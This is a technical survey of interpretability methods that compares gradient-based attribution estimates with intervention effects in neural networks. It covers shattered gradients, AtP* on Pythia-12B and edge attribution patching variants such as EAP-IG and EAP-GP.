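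Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how depth affects how quickly a network's gradient changes with its input. They built networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs per layer, gave them random weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, each ReLU that switches on adds a small weight to the slope, so the gradient changes like a random walk and nearby inputs still have similar gradients. With 24 layers, the plot of the gradient looks like white noise, and the gradient at one grid point barely helps predict the gradient at the next.

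Gradients at two inputs to a deep network can be nearly uncorrelated because few routes through the network are active for both inputs. A gradient is a sum over all routes from the input to the output, and a route contributes only if every ReLU on it is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in each layer are active for a typical input and a quarter are active for both of two typical inputs, so a unit that is active for one input is active for the other half the time. Over L layers, the two inputs share a fraction 1/2ᴸ of their active routes. Because the weights are random, the correlation between their gradients is also 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.001 at ten layers.

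Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decline considerably. In residual networks that also normalise their activations, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's contribution is scaled by 0.1. A transformer's residual stream is also a chain of skip connections, so the 1/2ᴸ result is a poor guide to language models.

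The theory covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect, but it doesn't remove it. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually added a tiny random perturbation to an image and plotted a trained Inception v3's gradient with respect to one pixel. The start and end images look the same to a person, and the network classified every image between them correctly, but the gradient fluctuated strongly throughout.

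### Counting units that switch

The most direct indicator of non-smoothness is the number of units that switch on or off along the path. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) introduced this count, and Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, applied it to trained networks:

1. Choose k evenly spaced points on the path.
2. Run the network at each point and write down a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every ReLU that is off.
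3. Count the entries that differ between neighbouring points, and add up the counts.

This takes k forward passes and no gradients. But the last point on the path is the intervention itself, so the researcher already knows Δ by the time the count is complete. The count is therefore more useful for explaining a disagreement than for predicting one with little compute.

It also leaves out most of what determines E. The absolute value function has one switch in either direction, but E is 1.98 in one direction and 0.02 in the other. A unit that switches on and off again between two points is not counted. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) points out that neighbouring regions can compute the same linear function, so a switch need not change the gradient. Smooth activation functions have no kinks to count. Novak and colleagues treated zero as the boundary for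 tanh units and got qualitatively similar results, but tanh is almost straight near zero, so a unit can cross that boundary with little change in slope.

A more informative version sums the changes in the gradient between neighbouring points, so it reflects the size of each jump. Novak and colleagues describe this sum as a measure of curvature, but they preferred counting because it took less computation. They needed gradients for every class on thousands of networks. For a single metric, the sum needs only one extra backward pass per point, which is practical for a shortlist of components.

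In their experiments on handwritten digits, trained networks also had fewer switches near the training images than away from them. This matters for the choice of replacement because a straight path between images of two different digits passes through blends that resemble neither, so it may cross more switches than a change that keeps the image realistic.

### Gradient variation under noise

A second indicator, which needs no interventions, is how much each component's gradient varies when a little random noise is added to the input. The researcher adds the noise, computes the gradient, and repeats this many times. SmoothGrad averages the noisy gradients to get a cleaner heatmap, and VarGrad takes their variance. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the input range worked well and that heatmaps changed little beyond 50 samples. Fifty samples take about as much computation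 as 150 forward passes, regardless of the number of components.

The variance of the gradient under noise detects a kink near the starting point well. For the absolute value at x = 0.01, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 puts 46% of the samples below zero, so the gradient flips between −1 and 1. At x = −0.99 the gradient stays the same across samples, which correctly indicates little disagreement for a move to 0.01. But the variance doesn't detect a distant edge. On the clipped ramp at x = 2, the edge is ten standard deviations away, so every sample has a gradient of zero and the variance is zero, although the replacement changes the output by 1. A small variance and a gradient near zero are therefore not evidence that a component is safe to ignore.

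The indicator can also give false positives. The noise changes all inputs at once, so a component's gradient may vary because the other components changed. Some noisy inputs also contain invalid values, such as pixels brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that up to 12.6% of SmoothGrad's sampling falls outside the valid range.

Smilkov and colleagues judged their heatmaps by eye and called their explanation of the noise a conjecture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applies the same smoothing to newer attribution maps but still leaves open whether the noise reflects real features of the model.

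### Finite differences at several step sizes

The third indicator repeats the partial replacement from the hand-worked examples at several fractions h, and divides each measured change by h:

D(h) = [M(a + hδ) − M(a)] / h.

As h shrinks, D(h) approaches the gradient estimate, and at h = 1 it equals the intervention effect. The steps in between show at what distance the estimate stops being valid. Three of the earlier functions give these values:

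| Function | Gradient estimate | D(0.01) | D(0.1) | D(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped ramp, 2 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Smooth version, 1 → 0 | −0.034 | −0.035 | −0.044 | −0.993 |
| Absolute value, 0.01 → −0.99 | −1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.98 |

For the absolute value function, the sign flips between steps of 0.01 and 0.1, which suggests a bend near the starting point. For the ramp, nothing changes until the step is larger than 0.1, so the edge that causes the change must be farther away. Neither the number of switches nor the variance under noise measures the distance to the bend or edge.

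Each step requires one forward pass per component, so the method takes too much compute for a full sweep. Very small steps can also cause large rounding errors. Many networks run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If M is around 10 and the network computes it in that format, the rounding error in D(0.01) can be as large as 6. Larger steps avoid this but, like a halfway replacement, can miss bumps.

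### The same computations on newer models

Recent studies run these computations on current architectures, but mostly to produce or compare heatmaps. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers, including several vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. The benchmark scores VarGrad as an explanation and doesn't test whether high variance indicates a wrong gradient. But it also runs gradient times input and occlusion on the same models, so its outputs could help test this.

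*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports that a method's robustness after smoothing usually correlates with its robustness before. Averaging over noise therefore doesn't make all methods equally robust.

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) offers an explanation of noisy gradients that doesn't depend on ReLUs. It writes each layer of a vision transformer as a matrix applied to the input, where the matrix itself depends on the input, as attention weights do. The derivative then has one term for the matrix and another for the rate at which the matrix changes. The second term can be large even when the matrix varies only slightly. For example, x · (1 + 0.01 sin(100x)) stays within 1% of x, but near x = 1 its slope swings between about 0 and 2. Replacing an input near 1 with 0 changes the output by about 1, but the gradient estimate of that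 change can be anywhere from about 0 to 2.

Wróbel and colleagues discard the second term and average the first over noise and small shifts of the image, which gives steadier heatmaps. This would also correct the estimate in the example. But it would make the estimate worse where a replacement really redirects attention, because the discarded term is then part of the effect.

For language models, *Noiser* (2025) compares occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients on models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. One of its measures is how much the output changes when high-scoring tokens are partly removed, where higher values are better. On one dataset, gradient times input scored 2.58 and occlusion 1.69 for the smallest model, Qwen2-0.5B. The order reversed for Llama3-8B, where gradient times input scored 1.94, integrated gradients 3.66 and occlusion 4.24. This would fit the bigger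 model being less linear, but two models from different families can't establish a trend. The results for two Gemma models of different sizes can't establish one either, because most of their values are identical to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

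## Saturated attention in Pythia-12B

The comparisons so far show gradient estimates and intervention effects disagreeing in trained networks, but they rarely identify the operation responsible. Kramár and colleagues looked for it in the Pythia family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They traced false negatives of attribution patching to saturation in the attention softmax and to near-cancellation between different routes through the network, which can occur even if the component itself isn't saturated. Their corrected method, AtP*, has a separate fix for each.

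One set of experiments studied the query, key, value and output of every attention head, and another studied the MLP neurons. Both treated each token position as a separate component. Each patch replaced a component's activation on the clean prompt with its activation on the corrupted prompt. The metric was the negative log probability of the clean prompt's next token. In the main factual example, the clean prompt gives the city as Barcelona and asks for the country, and the corrupted prompt gives Beijing instead.

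For neurons, Kramár and colleagues took the component's value after the activation function, a choice that affects the gradient estimate but not the intervention result. If a ReLU neuron's input moves from −1 to 2, the slope with respect to the input is zero at −1, so an estimate taken there misses the effect. The neuron's output moves from 0 to 2, and an estimate taken at the output multiplies that full change by the slope of everything downstream. Measuring at the output therefore removes one source of saturation. This solution isn't available for queries and keys, because the softmax comes after them.

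### Changing one key

Take one query, let s be its match score with the key at one position, and let R be the sum of e raised to the match score over all the other positions. The attention weight on the position is

p = eˢ / (eˢ + R) = σ(s − log R),

where σ is the sigmoid. Patching this key changes s and leaves R alone, so the weight follows a sigmoid. Write x for s − log R, which measures how far the score lies above the combined level of its competitors. At x = 8 the position receives 99.97% of the attention, and at x = −2 it receives 12%.

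| Move in x | Exact change in weight | Gradient estimate | Exact minus estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 → −2 | −0.880 | −0.003 | −0.877 |
| −2 → 8 | 0.880 | 1.050 | −0.170 |
| −1 → 1 | 0.462 | 0.393 | 0.069 |
| 8 → 6 | −0.0021 | −0.0007 | −0.0015 |

The first two rows show the same pattern as the clipped ramp. The gradient estimate is about 260 times too small when the score moves from 8 to −2, and 19% too large in reverse. The move from 8 to 6 also starts on the plateau, and the estimate is three times too small, but the error hardly matters because the weight barely changes. Saturation at the starting value causes a serious error only if the patch moves the score off the plateau.

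Patching a query changes its match scores with all the keys at once, so the sigmoid formula no longer applies. The slope of one attention weight with respect to another position's score is minus the product of the two weights, so all these slopes are still close to zero when a single weight is close to one.

### False negatives among queries and keys

Kramár and colleagues ranked the attention components of Pythia-12B on the city prompts by the size of the intervention effect and again by the size of the gradient estimate. Many components were false negatives, ranking high by intervention but low by gradient, and these were especially common among keys and queries.

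Kramár and colleagues also coloured each query and key by the largest change in attention probability that its patch caused. Many of the false negatives had large changes, as we would expect if saturation caused them. This is only a correlation, and large changes in attention could accompany large effects for other reasons. Stronger evidence is that a large share of the false negatives disappeared when the researchers repaired the softmax step and left the rest of the estimate unchanged. However, the plots cover only one prompt pair, and the researchers don't report how many false negatives there were or what share of them had large attention changes.

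The colouring amounts to an indicator that a researcher can compute for every query and key:

A = the largest absolute difference between an attention weight before the patch and the same weight after it.

A ranges from 0 to 1 and can be computed without running the later layers. Kramár and colleagues used it to explain errors but didn't test how well it predicts them. The table suggests caution, since A is 0.88 for both the move from 8 to −2 and its reverse, although only one is a miss. A is also fairly large for the move from −1 to 1, where the estimate is off by just 15%. Subtracting the linear prediction from the exact change, as in the last column, separates these cases better and needs hardly any extra computation. Both versions measure only what happens to the attention weights, so they will give false alarms when attention shifts in a head that has no influence on the metric.

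### Recomputing the softmax

The query-key correction replaces the linear approximation of the softmax with the exact calculation and keeps the linear approximation for everything after it:

1. Run both prompts, and store the queries and keys from each and the attention weights from the clean run.
2. Run one backward pass on the clean prompt to get the slope of the metric with respect to each attention weight.
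3. For each patched query, combine the corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax, which gives the weights after the patch.
4. For each patched key, combine the corrupted key with the clean queries to get its new match scores, and work out the new weights.
5. Multiply each change in weight by the slope for that weight, and add up the products. For a key, the sum runs over all the queries that can attend to it.

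A naive version of the fourth step needs on the order of T³ operations per head for a prompt of T tokens, because there are T keys to patch, each patch affects up to T queries, and each query has up to T weights. Using the sigmoid reduces this to T². Only the patched position's score changes, so its new weight p′ can be computed from its old weight p and the change in score, and the other weights are all multiplied by (1 − p′)/(1 − p). At 1,024 tokens, this takes about a million operations per head instead of a billion. The full correction, for all queries and keys, takes less compute than two forward passes. Plain attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, so the total is below six.

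A short calculation shows how the correction changes a score. Let g be the slope of the metric with respect to the weight on the patched position, and let ḡ be the average slope for the other positions, weighted by their attention. For one query and one key, the two estimates are:

- Gradient estimate: p(1 − p) × (change in score) × (g − ḡ)
- Corrected estimate: (p′ − p) × (g − ḡ)

They differ only in the change in weight. The correction makes the estimate about 260 times larger for the move from 8 to −2 and 16% smaller for the reverse move. So it also removes the overestimates that the softmax causes, although Kramár and colleagues designed it for the misses.

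Once the attention weights are correct, the head's output is too, because it is a weighted sum of value vectors that the patch doesn't change. Any remaining error comes from later layers, where the estimate still relies on the gradient.

Normalisation divides the residual stream by its length, and Nanda had suggested holding that divisor fixed in the backward pass. Kramár and colleagues worked through a toy model containing only this division. If the patch replaces a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length, holding the divisor fixed gives the exact answer, and the ordinary gradient is off by as much as the length of the output. The ordinary gradient is exact if the patch only makes the vector 10% longer, while holding the divisor fixed gives an error of 10%. Fixing the divisor is therefore likely to help when patching whole residual streams and to hurt when patching small components.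 Kramár and colleagues didn't test it on a language model.

### Routes that cancel

A component can affect the output directly, because the residual stream carries its contribution to the final layer, or indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Later layers sometimes compensate for a change in an earlier one, in which case the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs.

Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, so the intervention effect is 0.05. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but 5% too large in magnitude for the indirect effect, at −0.9975, the estimated total is 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value. A 5% error in the other direction would give 0.0975, nearly double the true value. The indirect effect is 19 times the size of the total, so a 1% error in it causes a 19% error in the total.

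In this example, nothing is saturated at the component. The approximation is good along both routes, and the disagreement E is only 0.0475, which is small compared with effects of about 1 and looks large only as a share of the total. Neither the attention indicator A nor a check for whether the component sits on a flat part of a curve would find the problem.

### Removing one layer from the gradient

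GradDrop, the second part of AtP*, disrupts the cancellation by blocking routes one layer at a time. For each layer, Kramár and colleagues set the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero, which removes only the routes through that layer, and recompute the estimates for all components. The final score is the average of the absolute estimates, with the sum divided by L − 1 instead of the number of layers, L, because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero.

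If the model in this example has 36 layers, as Pythia-12B does, and a single later layer carries the whole indirect effect, blocking that layer leaves the direct estimate of 1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 34 gives the plain estimate of 0.0025. The sum is 1.085, and dividing by 35 gives 0.031. The true effect is 0.05, so GradDrop moves the component much closer to its proper rank.

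The GradDrop score is not an estimate of the intervention effect in the usual sense, because it would still be about 0.03 if the two routes had cancelled exactly and the true effect were zero. Kramár and colleagues accept this kind of error because they verify the ranking by exact patching from the top down, which exposes the error with one forward pass. They also argue that the score will rarely be several times the plain estimate, since most components act independently of most layers.

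For a model with L layers, GradDrop needs L extra backward passes, or (L + 1)/2 if the researcher reuses intermediate results. With 36 layers, this takes as much compute as 37 to 72 forward passes per prompt pair, far more than the query-key correction.

To check that cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. A ratio well above one, such as the 20 in the example, means that indirect effects cancel most of the direct effect. Among MLP neurons on the city prompts, the three most significant false negatives that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. The first two fit the explanation well, but the third has no direct effect to cancel. Two of its indirect effects may have cancelled each other, which GradDrop can also correct,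 but the ratio can't confirm that. These results show that the mechanism exists in Pythia-12B, but three neurons on one prompt pair are too few to show how common it is.

### Averaging over prompts

A component whose two routes nearly cancel on one prompt pair will usually have a clear effect on others. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the attribution patching estimates across pairs, so one bad pair does little harm. Suppose the estimate is correct on nine pairs, where the effect is 0.5, but is 0.0025 instead of 0.05 on the tenth. The average estimate is then only about 1% too low. GradDrop can therefore improve the average only slightly, which makes its extra backward passes hard to justify. Averaging helps less with attention saturation when a head attends strongly to one position on every prompt.

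Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest the full AtP* for a single prompt pair. For a set of prompts, they suggest the query-key correction alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

The gradient estimate averages absolute values, but the paper defines a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average signed effect. If a component has an effect of +1 on one pair and −1 on another, its true contribution is 0 but its average estimate is 1, even if both gradient estimates are exact. So a disagreement between the averaged scores is not always a sign of non-linearity. Comparing Δ and Δ̂ on each pair before averaging avoids this problem.

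### How many components the ranking missed

Kramár and colleagues judged each method by the number of forward passes needed to find and verify the K components with the largest effects. The count includes the cost of the estimates. A perfect ranking would need K passes. The alternatives to attribution patching used only interventions:

- patching components one by one in random order;
- patching random sets and working out each component's share;
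- patching fixed blocks, then opening the blocks with the largest effects;
- grouping the blocks into larger blocks and searching downwards.

Attribution patching did significantly better than all of these, and AtP* improved on it further. But when Kramár and colleagues summarised the compute required in a single number, GradDrop often appeared to make the result worse, because its extra backward passes are counted even where it recovers nothing that attribution patching missed.

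Requiring all K components to be found makes the measure very sensitive to a single miss. If 99 of the top 100 components are among the first 150 in the ranking and the last is at place 20,000, finding all of them takes 20,000 interventions, while finding 90 takes at most 150. Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison with a target of 90% on the city prompts and on a prompt pair for indirect object identification. The number of interventions needed showed that AtP* still missed only a small minority of components. AtP* is the corrected method, and before the correction, the rank plot for attention components contained many pronounced misses.

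Those prompt pairs may be unusually easy, since the two prompts have the same form and differ in a few words. For a harder case, Kramár and colleagues paired two unrelated passages from the Pile, a large text dataset, chosen so that Pythia-410M predicted the next token well in both. A patch then inserts activations that have little to do with the clean prompt. Attribution patching and AtP* were only somewhat less effective there. They call this finding, from one random pair, tentative evidence that good results don't depend on carefully matched prompts.

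The direction of patching mattered more on indirect object identification. AtP* did notably worse when patches ran from the clean prompt into the corrupted one, the direction in Nanda's original procedure. Kramár and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for this. The hand-worked functions showed why direction can matter, but they don't explain why one direction is worse overall.

All these results concern ranks. Kramár and colleagues say they present no evidence on how closely the estimated sizes match the true ones, and they didn't assess how common false positives are. The results therefore support using attribution patching to choose what to verify, but they don't give a disagreement rate.

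### Bounding the largest missed effect

In the experiments, Kramár and colleagues knew the true effects. A researcher working on a new model does not, so AtP* comes with a statistical test for large effects further down the ranking, based on interventions on random sets of components:

1. Include each component in the set independently with a small probability q. Kramár and colleagues used 1% or 3%.
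2. Patch the whole set at once on a randomly chosen prompt pair, and record the change in the metric.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. For each component, compare the average change over the sets that contained it with the average over the sets that did not. The difference estimates its own effect.

Each forward pass adds information about every component, which is why the method scales to millions of them. The method assumes additivity, meaning that patching a set of components has roughly the same effect as the sum of patching each one separately. If components interact in pairs, the estimate for one component is off by q times the sum of its interactions. For example, if two heads back each other up, so that patching either alone has no effect but patching both has an effect of 1, each receives an estimate of 0.03 at q = 3%. The test concerns the effects of single components, so a low bound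 doesn't rule out such pairs.

Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, turns the estimates into a bound. Usually the hypothesis to reject is that an effect is absent. Here it is that a component has an effect of at least θ. With m for the average change, s for the standard deviation and n for the number of sets, and with + for sets that contained the component and − for the rest, the statistic is

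t = (θ − |m₊ − m₋|) / √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋).

A large t means that the observed difference is too small to be plausible if the true effect were θ. To claim that no unverified component reaches θ, the researcher must reject the hypothesis for every one of them, so even the largest p-value must be below the significance threshold. The bound is the lowest θ that meets this condition at the chosen confidence level.

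In a hypothetical example with 10,000 random sets and q = 3%, each component appears in about 300 sets. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of a difference is about 0.006. Among 20,000 components with no effect, the largest difference by chance would be around four standard errors, or 0.023. Confidence of 99% adds 0.014, so the bound is about 0.037 even though no component has an effect. Using four times as many sets would halve the bound.

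Kramár and colleagues plotted bounds at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence for all components outside the top 1,024 of the AtP* ranking. On a single prompt pair with one large missed effect, the bound fell to the size of that effect fairly early. On a set of prompts with no large miss, it kept falling as they drew more samples. On that set, the test also took much less compute than verifying 1,024 components on every pair. So a bound that levels off well above zero is a reason to look further, and the component with the largest p-value is a sensible one to patch next.

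The test assumes that the averages are roughly normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to hold when they inspected the data. They suggest a bootstrap, which resamples the measurements, as a safer alternative that takes more computation. The bound doesn't rely on gradients, so it works for any method of ranking components.

### Later tests

More recent evidence on GradDrop is less favourable. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, 2026) ranked the MLP neurons in three layers of Gemma-2-9B by plain attribution patching and by AtP*, then replaced the highest estimates with exact measurements. The table gives the remaining error, as a share of the total size of all effects in a layer, and the time per layer. Subject-verb agreement is the task of choosing the verb form that matches the subject.

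| Task | Error with no exact measurements | Error, plain ranking | Error, AtP* ranking | Seconds, plain | Seconds, AtP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 1.474% | 1.292% | 1.286% | 2.61 | 3.46 |
| Factual completion | 1.828% | 1.725% | 1.721% | 1.29 | 2.69 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.404% | 0.909% | 0.898% | 1.67 | 2.62 |

AtP* lowered the error by about 0.01 percentage points at most and took between a third longer and twice as long. The errors were computed on separate prompts and then averaged, so the comparison favours GradDrop more than a test on averaged effects would. But an error summed over 14,336 neurons changes little when the estimates for one or two of them are corrected, which is what GradDrop does. The result suggests that cancellation contributes little to the total error in these layers, which doesn't contradict the individual cases in Pythia-12B.

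The comparison also doesn't test the query-key correction, because neurons don't feed directly into a softmax. Zhang and Wang argue that local corrections in general, including AtP*, are incomplete. But the local quantity they measured is the curvature of a neuron's activation function, and their comparison of error rates omits AtP*. The query-key correction instead recomputes the softmax exactly, though this can't determine what an intervention means when several keys carry the same information and attention moves from one to another.

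## Edge scores in a small docstring model, and gradients sampled along the path

Kramár and colleagues tested how well gradient estimates rank components, but not how closely the estimated sizes match the measured ones. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compares estimated and measured sizes for edges, the connections that carry the output of one part of a transformer to the input of another.

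Every attention head and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the input of a node v is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes. Patching the edge from u to v replaces u's term in that sum with its value on the corrupted prompt. The other nodes that read from u still receive its clean output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect as

Δ̂ = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient of M with respect to the input of v).

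All the edges into v have the same gradient because each adds one term to the same sum, so one backward pass gives the gradients for every edge in the network.

### Weak agreement on the docstring task

Syed and colleagues tested an attention-only transformer that completes Python docstrings, the comments that document a function. The model was small enough for them to patch the edges one by one. They plotted the gradient scores against the patching scores and found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27). The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, and they conclude that the gradient scores overstate an edge's importance by about a factor of two.

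The slope doesn't support that conclusion. For an ordinary least-squares line that predicts the effect from the estimate,

slope = r × (spread of the effects) / (spread of the estimates),

where r is the correlation and the spread is the standard deviation. Here r is √0.27, or 0.52, so the ratio of the spreads is 0.531/0.52 = 1.02. The two sets of scores vary by almost the same amount. If every estimate were twice the true effect, with or without added noise that is unrelated to the effect, the estimates would have at least twice the spread.

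Fitting the line the other way round, to predict the estimate from the effect, gives a slope of 0.27/0.531 = 0.51, because the two slopes multiply to R². By the same reasoning, patching would overstate the gradient scores twofold. Both slopes are near one half because the correlation is near one half. A researcher who sees a large gradient score should expect a patching effect of roughly half that size, but the same would be true of any noisy predictor with the same spread.

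The paper's formula for the patching score takes an absolute value, while its formula for the gradient score keeps the sign. If the plot used these formulas, some of the scatter would come from this mismatch rather than from non-linearity.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports a bias in the opposite direction. EAP scores generally had a lower mean and standard deviation than the exact edge-ablation effects they approximate. EAP can therefore overestimate or underestimate effects, as the hand-worked functions suggest.

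### Moving the outlier edges gradually

In a second, more direct check, Syed and colleagues took the edge with the largest gradient score, moved its activation in small steps from the clean value to the corrupted one, and recorded the metric at each step. Plotting M(a + tδ) against t gives an interpolation curve. The gradient estimate is the height that the curve's tangent at t = 0 reaches by t = 1.

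Corrupting this edge slightly raised the logit difference, which surprised the researchers because corruption normally lowers it. The curve was concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening, so the initial tangent overshot the final value. Two other outliers had the same shape. For these three edges, the curves establish that the gradient overestimates the effect because the curve's slope falls along the path. The regression slope could not establish either point.

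But concavity leads to an overestimate only when the metric rises. The clipped ramp from 2 to 0 is concave too, and the estimate there is zero despite the drop. Syed and colleagues also chose these edges for their extreme gradient scores, which favours overestimates. Edges whose effects the gradient missed would be on the other side of the plot, near a gradient score of zero.

The two further outliers start at the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent each token and its position before the first layer. Syed and colleagues suggest that a weighted average of two embeddings is an anomalous input, since no real token has that vector, and that edges between later components don't show this effect. This is plausible, and the anomaly would affect the gradient as well as the middle of the curve. Even a tiny step from one real embedding toward another produces a blend, so the gradient measures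 the response to vectors that no real token has, while the patch inserts another real token's embedding.

### Good circuits from poor estimates

Despite the weak agreement, EAP did well at finding circuits, which is what it was designed to do. A circuit is a small set of edges that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. The main competing method was Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which goes through the network patching edges and removes those whose effect is below a threshold. Syed and colleagues compared both methods' results with circuits that researchers had already identified for indirect object identification, greater-than and docstrings.

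They scored the methods by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. EAP, which approximates patching, had the highest AUC on two tasks. On the third, ACDC, which uses patching directly, did better when it used KL divergence, a measure of how much the output distribution changes.

This is possible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose 10 of 1,000 edges have an effect of 1 and the rest have none. If nine of the ten get a gradient score of 0.3, the tenth gets 5 and the other 990 get 0, the AUC is perfect but R² is only 0.23, mostly because of the single fivefold overestimate. The real scores had a somewhat similar pattern. On indirect object identification, only six edges outside the known circuit had gradient scores beyond ±0.25.

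ACDC also removes edges in sequence rather than ranking them by their exact effects. Each decision depends on earlier ones, and an edge removed because it looked unimportant at the time isn't restored. ACDC's worse performance than EAP is therefore weak evidence about the value of exact measurements. In fact, running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept improved the results on the docstring task.

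So a large disagreement over an edge's score harms a circuit only if it moves the edge across the cutoff. Judging whether that happened here depends on the reference circuits, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect. A stricter test is to check whether the circuit works on its own.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, ran that test on GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. They ran the model on the clean prompt but gave every edge outside the circuit its corrupted activation. If the circuit is faithful, the metric stays close to its clean value. They scaled the result so that 1 is the full model's performance on clean prompts and 0 is its performance on corrupted ones. EAP's circuits shared most of their nodes with the reference circuits but were often less faithful than circuits found with a better estimate, so high overlap doesn't show that the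 errors in the scores were harmless.

### Averaging the gradient over blended prompts

The better estimate was EAP-IG, which combines EAP with integrated gradients. Hanna and colleagues designed it to catch EAP's false negatives on flat stretches, a weakness that *Beyond Patching* (2026) also describes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run both prompts and store the output of every node.
2. Blend the token embeddings of the two prompts at m evenly spaced points. The last point is the clean prompt itself.
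3. Run a forward and a backward pass at each point, and record the gradient with respect to the input of every node.
4. Average these gradients, and multiply by the change in the output of u.

Hanna and colleagues used m = 5. The extra passes also make KL divergence usable as a metric, even though its gradient on the clean prompt is exactly zero.

They tested six tasks, including indirect object identification, greater-than and subject-verb agreement, and looked for circuits that keep 1% to 2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of the model's performance. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, but circuits built from exact patching scores sometimes beat both. Even better circuits may exist, because exact patching scores measure the effect of each edge alone, and one edge can compensate when another is patched.

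The last of EAP-IG's five gradients is taken at the clean prompt, so the same run also gives the plain EAP score. An edge with a small EAP score and a large EAP-IG score may be a false negative of plain EAP, which makes it a good edge to patch first.

The gap between the two scores can be misleading, however, because EAP-IG changes the whole prompt and not just the edge. Let M = x · y, as when an attention weight x multiplies a value y, and let both go from 1 on the clean prompt to 0 on the corrupted one. Patching x alone changes M from 1 to 0. Since M is linear in x while y stays at 1, the starting gradient gives this change of −1 exactly. At EAP-IG's five points, y is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the average gradient is 0.6 and the score is −0.6. Averaging the gradients here introduces a 40% error into an estimate that was correct. The gap shows that the gradient changes between the two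 prompts, but the gradient may still be constant along the path of this particular edge.

One could instead interpolate each node's output while keeping its inputs clean. Marks and colleagues proposed a similar method at about the same time. Hanna and colleagues report that it needs more compute as the model gets deeper and finds circuits that are about as good. For a shortlist of edges, partially replacing one edge at a time is still the cleaner test.

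### How much the scores vary between inputs

The edges these methods select also depend on which prompts the researcher uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measures this for EAP-IG by comparing circuits from repeated runs. It measures their overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either.

| Task | Model | Mean overlap | Variation in overlap | Variation in circuit error |
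|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Indirect object identification | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Indirect object identification | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The variation is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.64 means they share 78% of their edges. In the Llama models, the circuits' error varied less than their overlap did, so different sets of edges performed about equally well. The large variation for GPT-2 small is relative to a mean error of only 0.01.

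Plain EAP scores had a higher coefficient of variation than exact ablation scores, even though they varied less in absolute terms. Saturation could cause this higher relative variation. On the smooth curve 1 − exp(−5x), returning x to zero from 0.8 or from 1.2 changes the output by almost the same amount, 0.98 or 1.00, but the two gradient estimates differ by a factor of about five. A much higher relative variation between prompts in the estimate than in the measured effect is therefore a warning sign of saturation, though checking for it requires interventions on several prompts.

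### A path that avoids flat stretches

EAP-IG still takes some of its samples where the gradient is near zero. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined one edge on the indirect object identification task and found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. Three of EAP-IG's five points lie within those stretches or on their boundaries. They call this the saturation effect and choose a different path to avoid it.

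GradPath is a path that starts at the clean activation. At each step, the method computes the gradient of the squared distance between the model's current output and its output with the corrupted activation, then moves the activation in the direction that reduces this distance fastest. After k = 5 steps, it averages the gradients of the loss at the visited points and multiplies the average by the full difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

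The table gives the results on GPT-2 small for circuits that keep 2.5% of the edges. Faithfulness is in percent.

| Method | Faithfulness, indirect object identification | Seconds | Faithfulness, greater-than | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9 | 12.6 | 96.3 | 11.7 |
| EAP-IG | 62.4 | 49.7 | 97.6 | 44.3 |
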